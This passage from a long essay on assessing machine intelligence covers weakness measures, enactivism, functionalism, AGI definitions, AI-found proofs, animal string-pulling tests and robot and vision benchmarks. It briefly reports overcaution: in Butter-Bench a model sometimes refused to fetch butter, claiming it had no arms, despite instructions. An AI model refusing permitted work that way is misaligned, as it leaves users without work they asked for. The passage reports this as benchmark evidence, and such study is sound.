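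According to Bennett, each extra statement in a policy's extension doubles the number of tasks it generalises to. One new fact has therefore made {a} four times as likely to generalise as {b}, although the switches work as before. The choice of vocabulary affects the result here just as the choice of reference machine affects Legg and Hutter's score, where a machine with a built-in instruction for biased coins favoured the player who was good with biased coins.

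Some comparisons hold in any vocabulary that can express them. Every statement that contains both a and b contains b, so {b} is weaker than {a, b} in any vocabulary that has both facts. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* uses a similar comparison when it calls one system more adaptable than another if it completes all the other's tasks and some more. That rule requires no counting or weighting, but it can't rank two systems when each completes tasks the other can't, and most interesting comparisons are between such systems.

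Bennett describes weakness as a property of function, unlike simplicity, which is a property of form. But weakness also depends partly on form. The statements {a, b} and {a, b, a=b} are both true only when both switches are on, yet their weaknesses are 2 and 1. Adding information that a statement already implies lowers its weakness without changing when it is true.

The result also depends on how we write down the task. Someone who watched the machine turn b on when a was on could not tell whether its goal was to have b on or to make b match a. Bennett's definition requires us to choose between these goals in advance. The example lists {a, b} as a correct output and leaves out {a, a=b}, although both are true only when both switches are on. This makes {b} a correct policy and {a=b} an incorrect one. If the example had listed {a, a=b} instead, {b} would have been incorrect and the weakest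 correct policy would have been {a=b}, with a weakness of 7. The machine would then have turned b off when it found a off. Listing both outputs would have left no correct policy.

### Does anything stay the same without a chosen vocabulary?

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, uses the dependence on vocabulary to argue against simplicity. A complete vocabulary would contain every possible fact rather than a selection. It would include a single fact for "both switches are on", so a policy that needs two facts in a smaller vocabulary would need only one. Every policy could then be equally short. Bennett concludes that there is no objective complexity, and that things look simple or complex only through the vocabulary of some body or machine.

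Weakness is supposed to still work as a measure in the complete vocabulary, and to some extent it does. The two switches have four states, so there are 16 possible sets of states, including the empty set, and 942 statements. The policies {a} and {b} tie again, with 248 completions each, because the complete vocabulary has no gaps that could favour one switch.

But the proof about complexity has a flaw. It treats the single fact "both on" as equivalent to {a, b} because they are true in the same state. Bennett's definition of equivalence requires the same extension, and a statement's extension contains only statements that include all of its facts. "Both on" has 128 such completions and {a, b} has 64, so they aren't equivalent. Counting states instead of statements would repair this, because each is true in one state. But Bennett says we can't know the underlying states of the real world,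 so we couldn't count them.

Simple explanations tend to generalise well in practice. Bennett argues that this is because weak policies generalise, and useful vocabularies let us express weak policies briefly. Similarly, people picked up by an ambulance are more likely to die than other people, but mainly because bad injuries cause both the ambulance ride and the death. Anyone who had to build a language from 100 words would choose "hot" before "sultry", because it is useful more often. Natural selection and human designers also favour useful vocabularies, since a body or a computer has room for only a limited number of facts.

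### The body as part of the score

Bennett's answer to the problem of the added fact is that the vocabulary is the system's embodiment, so a tester can't choose it like a notation. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) say in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because two organisms that did would have the same body. On this view, adding "a is on and b is off" describes a different machine, perhaps one with a detector for that combination, and we should expect its score to differ.

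That is a fair reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes systems harder to compare. If each body has its own vocabulary, a weakness of 7 in one and a weakness of 5 in another count different things. To deal with this, Bennett first defines a task in the complete vocabulary, then translates it into each body's vocabulary. A body suits the task if it makes a very weak correct policy possible.

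Bennett measures this with a quantity called utility, which is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs:

ε(γ) = max(|E_π| − |O_γ|)

Here γ is the task, E_π is the extension of a correct policy π, and O_γ is the set of correct outputs. For the switch task, utility is 5 − 2 = 3. If a task has only one correct policy, and that policy allows nothing beyond the correct outputs, utility is 0 and preferring weak policies makes no difference.

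Bennett comes closest to measuring the whole system in Proposition 1, which states an upper bound on intelligence. The most intelligent system for a task has the vocabulary that gives the highest utility, and within that vocabulary it follows the weakest correct policy. The bound covers body and policy together, so nobody has to say how much of the intelligence belongs to each.

The complete vocabulary always reaches the maximum. For the switches, it has 64 correct outputs (all the completions of {a, b}), and utility rises from 3 to 248 − 64 = 184. But the weakest correct policy is still {b}, so the machine would turn on the same switch as before. Bennett acknowledges that beyond some point a larger vocabulary increases utility without changing the weakest policies. High utility can therefore reflect the number of available statements rather than any difference in what the machine does.

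A real system can't have the complete vocabulary. The number of possible facts doubles with every additional state. The eight bits in Bennett's arithmetic experiment have 256 states and so 2²⁵⁶ possible facts, a number with 78 digits. Bennett also cites the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's result that a bounded region can hold only a finite amount of information. Even a vocabulary that would physically fit might make learning too slow, because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of facts. Bennett accepts that the upper bound is unattainable and recommends raising utility while keeping the vocabulary small, so an engineer has to decide how to balance the two.

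Finding even a good body is hard. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* describes it as a search by trial and error through an infinite space of embodiments. Evolution has done this for animals over a very long time, but an engineer can try only a few designs. The bound is therefore an ideal, as AIXI was for Hutter, and a tester can't use it to measure how far a robot falls short of the best possible one.

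The tester has a limited vocabulary too. Bennett says that we always measure through some selection of facts rather than the complete vocabulary. A camera, a list of test questions and a scoring program are all selections. The formalism defines the objective score, but only an observer who knew every state of the world could calculate it, and any actual test would depend on the tester's instruments.

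Bennett's description of current AI also gives testers a reason to examine the parts separately. Bennett argues that organisms adapt at many levels, from cells to behaviour, and that this makes them more efficient learners than machines. Training a typical machine-learning system changes the model but not the chip or the software libraries beneath it. If so, testers can hold those lower levels constant while comparing models. The case for scoring only the whole is stronger for animals, whose bodies change as they learn.

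### An enactive evaluation of language models

Bennett's measure has been hard to apply beyond toy problems, but other researchers have tried to apply enactive ideas to testing real AI. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) argues that static benchmarks treat models as isolated predictors and so miss how models, people and institutions shape one another. Johnson calls these exchanges Machine–Society–Human Loops. For example, a property website's price estimate can influence what sellers ask and buyers pay, and those prices can then become data for later estimates. Johnson wants evaluations to describe such processes and show whose values a system expresses, without declaring which values are right.

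The thesis puts this into practice with the World Values Benchmark, which Johnson developed during a year at Google Research. The benchmark uses questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey on subjects such as religion, family and abortion. It compares a language model's answers with those of people in different countries.

The benchmark scores how strongly the model favours each possible answer and converts these scores into percentages. The result is a spread of answers, like a country's survey results. A model that gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49% therefore gets a very different result from one that gives "yes" 99%, although both would write "yes" if they always chose the likelier answer.

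The answers depended heavily on wording. Google's 2022 language model PaLM responded differently when Johnson asked how important religion was in its life, how unimportant it was, or how "unimportant or important" it was. The first version of the benchmark used one prompt for each question and gave unstable results. Johnson then averaged over sets of paraphrases, and later added a statistical correction for the model's tendency to favour certain answer wordings regardless of the question.

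Johnson measures the gap between the model's answers and a country's by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, then, using its answers as the baseline, its divergence is about 0.03 bits from a country that splits 60 to 40 and about 1.49 bits from one that splits 10 to 90. On a question about objecting to homosexuals as neighbours, PaLM's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands.

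These measurements are of expressed values, not intelligence, and they don't produce a ranking from worse to better. Being close to Vietnam on one question is neither a success nor a failure. Varela and colleagues' standard of viability also didn't rank the organisms that met it, but Johnson avoids ranking deliberately, to describe differences in values without imposing a standard.

The benchmark covers less of the system than Johnson's theory does. Johnson measures a model combined with a set of prompts and compares it with several human populations. The only data about society are survey results that people produced without the model. The comparison is useful, but it leaves out the feedback loops between the model and society, because nobody talks with the model during the test and no institution reacts to its answers.

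Johnson's method is also in tension with the philosophy behind it. Johnson argues that a prompt helps create the answer rather than uncovering one already in the model. But averaging over paraphrases is a standard way to remove the influence of wording and estimate something more stable. If the model has no such stable property, the average describes only how it responds to that particular set of prompts, and a different set could give a different result. If the average stabilizes as Johnson adds more paraphrases, the model does have a stable tendency that a tester can separate from any one prompt.

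Johnson's proposals for AI agents come closer to testing the loops. Johnson suggests following an agent's behaviour over time, including its memory, tools and users, and examining how a small disturbance or an early action affects what happens later. For instance, a tester could change one entry in an agent's memory and run the same job again. Any consistent difference between the runs would show how much that entry mattered. Even a test of the whole system would therefore change one part at a time.

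## Can a mind without a body be assessed as software?

A tester can study one part of a system at a time only if that part stays the same in a new setting. Functionalists think a mind can stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism holds that a state is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in a cognitive system, whatever it is made of. If so, a program that gave its states the right roles would have the same mind on any computer that ran it properly.

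### Hunger in an octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states* (first published in 1967 under another title), compares two theories of pain. One identifies pain with a physical and chemical state of the brain. Its defenders have to find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they hurt, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. They also have to find such a state for every other kind of mental state. Putnam thought a single failure would refute the theory, for example if hunger had one chemistry in mammals and another in octopuses, and that such a case almost certainly exists. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different materials can realize the same mental state.

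Putnam proposes instead that pain is a functional state, which he describes with a machine table. The table gives the probabilities of a creature's next state and movements for each combination of current state and sensory inputs. Suppose a creature has two states. In state 1 it ignores food, and a signal from an empty stomach moves it to state 2. In state 2 it has a 0.9 probability of eating any food it meets, and a full stomach moves it back to state 1. On this view, state 2 is hunger, whether nerve cells or transistors produce it.

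Putnam's account gives less support to testing software alone than people often assume. He calls pain "a functional state of a whole organism" and takes the physical make-up of its sense organs and motor organs as given. He also finds it natural to require that the organism have sensors that normally signal damage to its body. On this account, an engineer could replace the octopus's nerves with chips, but removing its arms would change the inputs and outputs that the table describes.

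Functionalism also leaves open which roles matter. Someone could agree that hunger is a role and still deny that computation is enough to fill it. To conclude from Putnam's view that a mind could be made only of software, a functionalist needs to add that the roles are computational and that a mind doesn't need a body's senses and movements.

### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) argues that there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks without ever having been able to sense anything. He is answering critics who say that language models can't think because nothing connects their words to the world. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. This floating man has senses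 but isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no senses, inputs or outputs. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes.

We seem able to conceive of this pure thinker without contradiction. Chalmers holds that whatever we can conceive is possible unless something defeats the inference, so he looks for defeaters. Each candidate has a weak form, which applies to some thinking, and a strong form, which applies to all of it. Only the strong form would rule out the pure thinker. It is widely accepted that some concepts, such as red, can consist partly of sensory representations, but Chalmers thinks the evidence that all concepts do, including the concept of two, is poor. He treats embodied and enactive theories the same way. Some thinking may consist partly of bodily processes or movement, but arithmetic doesn't seem to. Even the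 argument for Otto's notebook, which Chalmers wrote with Clark, assumes that some thinking happens without any notebook.

A critic could still say that human thought has a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses, and that an AI without it is doing something other than thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking." He replies that a system that schminks would be on a par with a human who thinks. A tester who scores answers wouldn't notice the difference.

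The pure thinker could think about itself, mathematics, causes and laws, but it couldn't fully grasp red, pain or walking. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing connects it to him. Chalmers then adds text input and output, which makes the being more like a language model. It can now think about Obama, since the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that began with him, but it still has only a second-hand idea of red.

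Adding senses may not improve a language model's test scores much. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 got similar results on standardized tests such as law exams. He accepts that one reason is that the training text already contains much that people learned through their senses, which helps his opponents' case. He argues only that a lack of senses doesn't prove language models can't think, and doesn't claim that they do.

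Conceivability is modest evidence, and Chalmers says his own arguments are far from conclusive. They also provide no output that a tester could score. If two pure thinkers were in sealed boxes, one proving new theorems and the other repeating that one plus one is two, no exam could distinguish them, because neither could receive a question or give an answer. The version with text can take an exam, but only because the text gives it an environment again.

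### Four traits and an online agent

Ma and Narayanan examine five established definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's, and conclude that an agent with four traits would satisfy all of them. They then ask which of those traits require grounding, the link between an agent's symbols and something outside them.

| Trait | What it takes, according to Ma and Narayanan | Needs grounding? |
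|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Knowing the current state and a desired one, and ranking states as better or worse | Yes |
| Prediction | Finding statistical patterns in a signal | No |
| Understanding causes | Acting and observing what changes | Yes |
| Learning from experience | Ranking states, and using past results to reach better ones | Yes |

Ma and Narayanan find no trait of intelligence that needs a physical body. For prediction, they point out that language models imitate human text well enough to pass the Turing test. For learning, they cite programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error in purely digital environments.

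Ma and Narayanan then imagine an agent with all four traits. It is a language model that runs on a server, browses the internet, keeps notes in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals and carries out its direct instructions, but contributes no ideas. If told to earn a certain sum by a deadline, the agent might sell code fixes, data processing and small programs, work out which pays best, and do more of that. The human moves the money, completes identity checks and gets the agent onto websites that block bots. Ma and Narayanan argue that an optimal version of this agent could handle arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the human could.

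One objection is that digital worlds contain too little information to substitute for the real one. Ma and Narayanan reply that a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly if it samples it at twice its highest frequency, and that human eyes and ears also have limited resolution. They consider the lack of information a practical problem, though they concede that AI will probably arise first in embodied systems.

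Another objection is that only a body can provide physical intuition, such as a feel for how objects fall. Those who think a mind can be assessed without a body answer that an agent that operates online doesn't need this intuition, and that programs have learned some of it from images alone. They admit that learning it from images is very inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to learn the rest.

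They also reply to biologists and neuroscientists who think intelligence is based on the drive to stay alive. In their view, survival is just one difficult, long-running goal in a changing world, and an equally difficult goal in a rich digital world could require as much intelligence.

### What the list leaves out

If the four traits together are enough for intelligence, and an agent can have all of them without a body, then intelligence doesn't require a body. The reasoning is valid, so the argument depends on whether the list of traits is complete. An enactivist would add a fifth trait, having something at stake for oneself, which Di Paolo and Thompson think requires a body that has to keep itself going. The online agent would then not qualify as intelligent. Ma and Narayanan rule this out by classifying feelings, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as human properties rather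 than intelligent ones. They accept that an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent, and acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions.

Ma and Narayanan's claim that intelligence does require grounding is less secure. Chalmers's pure thinker has no link to anything outside itself, yet it could presumably prefer a finished proof to an unfinished one, and so have a goal. They could reply that the rules of proof, like those of chess, are a consistent environment. But then any game with fixed rules would provide grounding, and the requirement would exclude very little.

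More importantly for a tester, an agent with no body still has an environment. The online agent keeps its memory in files and its skills partly in tools, and it borrows a body whenever a website requires proof of identity. Its earnings depend on its customers. If five thousand copies start selling the same code fixes, the price will probably fall and each copy will earn less, even though the software hasn't changed. Ma and Narayanan also assume that computing and energy cost the agent essentially nothing, which excludes the conditions where hardware matters most. Their argument gives a tester good reason to ignore arms and legs, but the tester still has to decide which files, tools, people and markets to hold constant.

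### Definitions of general intelligence

Researchers have to make the same kind of decision when they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities. An influential early attempt was the Levels of AGI framework, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023 (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The framework's creators, Morris and colleagues, judged systems by the tasks they could perform, whatever processes they used (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). By that standard, a missing body counts against a system only if the chosen tasks require one.

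*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes the body. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities match or exceed a well-educated adult's in breadth and strength. It scores AI on ten domains, each worth 10%, taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. One version of that theory, described in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), lists sixteen broad abilities, including touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to test the mind itself and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

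The definition doesn't require limbs, but it still tests vision, hearing and speed, so it only partly separates mind from equipment. Speed, one of the ten domains, covers reading speed, writing speed, reaction time and how fast the system can move a pointer. Gao and colleagues' comparison of online services showed that a model's writing speed depends heavily on who runs it. Visual and auditory processing are two more domains, worth 20 points together. GPT-4 scored zero on both, and a text-only thinker of the kind Chalmers describes would lose most of those points too, however well it reasoned.

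*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions of this kind leave out autonomous agency but don't specify whether answering prompts is enough. A model that only answers questions could therefore get the same score as an agent that decides what to do next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google's 2026 successor to the Levels framework, again starts from human cognition and proposes a taxonomy of the aspects an AGI should match.

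*Physical AI* (2026) takes the opposite approach, setting the goal of "Physical AGI", which must act effectively across different tasks, environments and embodiments, and keep learning without a redesign for each task. This definition requires the system to have some body, but it assumes that the same system can move from one body to another. The part that moves is at least partly separable from each body, so a tester could score it by its results in many bodies, much as Rückert and Neumann compared controllers across simulated pendulums.

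### Ten thousand agents and a proof

In September 2026 a system with no body solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow starting from rest, driven by a smooth outside force, can break down by reaching unlimited speed in a finite time.

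OpenAI used an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, to run groups of agents that could write and run code, search a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Its staff asked some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, for fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then gave this result to agents they moved from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, and used the coding tool Codex to gather and share each group's best ideas. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verify it.

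The problem is about moving fluids, but the system had no physical experience of water. This is strong evidence against the idea that the hardest abstract thinking needs a body at the time of thinking. It also counts against Ma and Narayanan's concession that intelligence would probably arise first in embodied systems.

But mathematics is also where we would expect a body to matter least. It is the first subject Chalmers gives his pure thinker, and its problems have exact rules and a definite test of success. We can't infer from the result how the same agents would do at nursing or carpentry.

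The agents also relied on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force in their version wasn't smooth enough to settle the problem. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had also been working on related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies seeing their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

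### Whose proof is it?

OpenAI's account carefully credits the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". The proof came from a model, thousands of copies of it, their tools, published mathematics and a few people who moved agents around. Simple arithmetic shows why the credit is hard to divide.

Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of producing a correct proof at each attempt, and can't recognise which of its proofs are correct. With a single attempt it succeeds 0.1% of the time, even if it has a perfect proof checker. With 10,000 attempts and no checker, it produces about ten correct proofs and nearly 10,000 wrong ones, so picking one at random still succeeds only 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 attempts and a checker, it succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. The whole gain comes from combining the extra attempts with the checker.

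The model still matters. With the same number of attempts and the same checker, a model with a one-in-a-billion chance of success per attempt would succeed overall about 0.001% of the time. A tester could therefore rank models fairly by putting each one in the same system, even though no share of the success can be credited to the model alone.

OpenAI's agents shared ideas rather than guessing separately, so the real interaction was more complicated. OpenAI gives no result for one agent working alone or for 10,000 agents running an older model, so nobody can estimate what the new model contributed. The mid-run switch makes this harder still. According to OpenAI, the Lean check came after the agents had found the proof, so it mainly confirmed that the proof was correct.

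Functionalism also doesn't settle whether intelligence belongs to an individual agent or to a group. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain, Putnam proposed that nothing that feels pain can divide into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed to feel pain. A parallel rule for intelligence would credit the individual agents and never the group, because each agent can solve problems by itself. That seems wrong for mathematics, where a team can prove what none of its members could prove alone. Someone who defines the mind by roles and not materials has no obvious reason to credit only a single copy of a model and not a group of copies.

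The verdict also depends on whether the measure counts cost. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, and Quanta Magazine reports an estimate of several million dollars from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck. Legg and Hutter's score would not include this cost, whereas Bennett counts a system as less intelligent if it needs more resources to do equally well.

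The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a much older conjecture about prime numbers, involved a closer partnership with a person. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that he had found it with the company's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he moved the search out of a simpler setting in the hope of combining two ideas, and that a late suggestion from Claude was crucial. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis, although the attempt led to a related new result. Alpöge's guidance may explain the later success, but the model, the computing power and the time available may also have changed.

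A finished proof is much easier to assess in isolation than whoever produced it. 科学网's *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) reports that dozens of researchers independently compiled the roughly 17 million lines of Lean code behind the Riemann proof and obtained identical proof files, which several separately written checkers then accepted. People still had to confirm that the code states the conjecture mathematicians meant, but after that the verdict depends on neither the computer nor the author. A checker would accept the same file from a mathematician, a model or someone who typed it by chance, so the verdict can't be used to tell which of them is intelligent.

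### The enactivist reply

An enactivist can accept both proofs and argue that they support the whole-system view. People chose the problems, wrote the mathematics that the models learned from, and will decide what the results mean. The agents gained nothing by succeeding. On this view, the intelligence belongs to a community of living mathematicians who use the models as a powerful instrument.

Varela and colleagues' own definition of intelligence complicates this reply, because an agent can meet it by joining an existing world of significance. Agents seem to come close to doing so when they read mathematicians' papers, exchange millions of messages and contribute a theorem that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Only the later version of the theory clearly excludes these agents, because it requires a self-maintaining body.

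The enactivist also has to explain how abstract problem-solving can depend on bodily sense-making when these agents had no body. The best answer is that the agents inherited the results of people's sense-making through their training text, and Chalmers's point about that text partly supports this. But then the body is a past cause of the agents' abilities, as walking was of the kittens' vision in Held and Hein's experiment. A tester can measure a kitten's vision without repeating its early walking, and can measure a trained model without the people who wrote its training text.

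Inherited text can't explain every case. One of the programs that Ma and Narayanan cite became better at Go than any human without studying human games. People did supply the rules and decide that winning mattered, as an enactivist could object, but examiners also choose the questions for human students, and the students still get credit for their answers.

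## Does a failed test show a lack of intelligence or an unsuitable body?

An examiner can also choose tests that suit one kind of body better than another. Psychologists who compare species learned this from gibbons, which did badly at a common test called string-pulling. The animal is given several strings, only one of which is attached to food that is out of reach, and it should pull that string if it understands the problem. In Scientific American's *Different Minds*, the primatologist Frans de Waal recalls that the gibbons did nothing, so researchers judged them less intelligent than other primates.

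In 1967 Benjamin Beck tested a different explanation. A gibbon's hooklike hands are excellent for swinging through trees but poor at picking things up. When Beck raised the strings so that gibbons could grasp them, they solved the problem. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* describes the original task as reaching for a banana with a thin stick, but also attributes the failure to the gibbon's hands.

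In Beck's experiment, the gibbons still had to work out which string led to the food, so their earlier failure must have come largely from the mismatch between their hands and the apparatus. That failure is therefore not a reason to think gibbons unintelligent, but their later success doesn't prove that they understand strings. *Does bumblebee preference of continuous over interrupted strings in string-pulling tasks indicate means-end comprehension?* lists simpler explanations for success at such tests. An animal may pull towards whichever food is nearest, or keep pulling because it sees the food approach. New Caledonian crows without experience of strings could not solve a version with a broken string when they had a restricted view of the approaching food.

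### Competence and performance

Beck's gibbons illustrate the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as carefully as psychologists apply it to infants and animals. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something, which suggests that they expected the floating one to fall.

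Sometimes an agent still fails after the experimenter has adapted the test to its body. Chimpanzees can't speak English, perhaps because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

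Firestone draws three rules for comparing people and machines from experiments on programs that recognise images:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program call a cat a dog. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool programs that viewed the picture through a model of the human retina. The altered cats now had visibly doglike features, and people who saw them briefly also called them dogs.
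- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some programs confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone gave people similar choices, and people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each of them.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Programs seemed to decline gradually instead, but the experimenters had chosen the pieces using human volunteers. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces using the program, its accuracy collapsed too.

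Firestone also describes a failure that none of these rules explains. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge simple drawings. The networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The networks chose between only two answers, as people did, and human eyesight is unlikely to have given people an unfair advantage. Firestone therefore treats this as a real difference between people and those networks.

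Nobody can test an agent in every possible way, so someone who believes it is intelligent could still blame its failure on some other limit. That explanation is worth taking seriously only if it makes a prediction that a test could disprove. Beck's explanation did, because it predicted that gibbons would improve if they could grasp the strings, and the test could have shown that they didn't.

### Language models in charge of a robot

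The Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that began in 2019, adapted tests of animal intelligence for software. Each agent controls a simulated body that has to find food, move objects or avoid danger. Firestone warned that the competition's scores would be hard to interpret unless researchers considered what limits an agent's performance. When researchers tried language models in the same environment in 2024, children outscored them. But a model that fails to reach the food may have reasoned badly about where the food was, or only steered badly.

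Robotics companies often use a language model to plan and a second model to turn the plan into joint movements. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), from the company Andon Labs, wanted to test only the planner, so in *Butter-Bench* they used a small wheeled robot too simple to need the second model. The language model picks commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" or "go to this point on the map", and can send people messages. Its job is to deliver butter. Six models attempted each task five times.

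| Task | Average of the six models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the exit | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 10% | 20% | 67% |
| Divide a long route into short moves | 20% | 60% | 100% |
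| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Over all six tasks, people averaged 95% and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. The three human operators didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand. They controlled the same robot with the same tools through a web page, so the robot's body can't explain the gap. The interface can't easily explain it either, because Sharrock and colleagues designed it to be easy for models rather than people.

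Scores for single tasks are less reliable guides to competence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero at finding the butter, but in one attempt it correctly suspected that the butter was in a paper bag. It turned to get a better view, turned too far and gave up because it was lost. It also got the top score for planning a route, 60%, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck. The models kept choosing straight lines through walls, and after repeated failures the robot sometimes drifted round the corner by accident.

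An agent can also be wrong about its body. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although its instructions explained what the robot could do. Other models tried to drive down stairs until the researchers told them they were controlling a wheeled robot.

These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of more recent robots, grades autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3, a robot follows instructions in ordinary language through several steps, and a person helps when it asks. At level 4, it works without anyone on site. The survey found no evidence of robots working at level 4 for sustained periods across a broad range of tasks. But it describes complete robots, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty comes from planning and how much from movement.

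### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions, with no robot, tools or harness. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. An original was included only if at least three out of four people solved it and at least one of a panel of earlier models got it wrong at least once.

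The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues are more interested in consistency, so they also estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The estimate is 92.4% of families for GPT-6.2 Astra and averages 85.8% for the top five models. Gemini 4 Neon answers 96.8% of questions correctly. If its mistakes were random, it would get all sixteen answers right for only 59% of families, but its estimate is 85.8% because its mistakes cluster on particular questions.

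People also get some of these questions wrong. On the originals that made it into the exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, below the single-try score of each of the top twelve models. All four people were right on only 86 of the 136 originals, or 63%. Four different people answered once each, so this figure doesn't measure human consistency, but it does make 100% an unrealistic human standard. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

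People and models made more errors on different kinds of questions. Before Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that too many people missed, people scored 84% on visual questions and 76% on mathematical and rule-following ones. The models scored 83% on the original visual questions in the final exam and 98% on the original mathematical ones. People worked without calculators or copy-and-paste, and some of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence.

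Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounts for 31% and miscounting objects for 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes by reading one wrong answer for each question a model had failed. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and attributed 72% to visual perception. The 73% figure mostly describes weaker models, because the six lowest-ranked ones gave about two thirds of the wrong answers. It also partly reflects the choice of questions, 58% of which include a picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which uses 2,876 visual questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on tasks that people find easy.

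Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. Across all 18 models, higher effort added an average of 28.5 points on questions about obeying constraints and 1.9 points on questions about counting objects.

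### Is perception part of the agent?

A tester who considers a model's vision equipment, like a gibbon's hands, might leave out the visual questions. The table gives the consistency scores with and without them. The third column is an average of the exam's other three categories, each weighted by its number of families.

| Model | All questions | Without the visual category | Visual category only |
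|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% | 86.8% | 69.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 76.4% | 79.3% | 71.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% | 80.4% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 68.9% | 81.5% | 47.9% |

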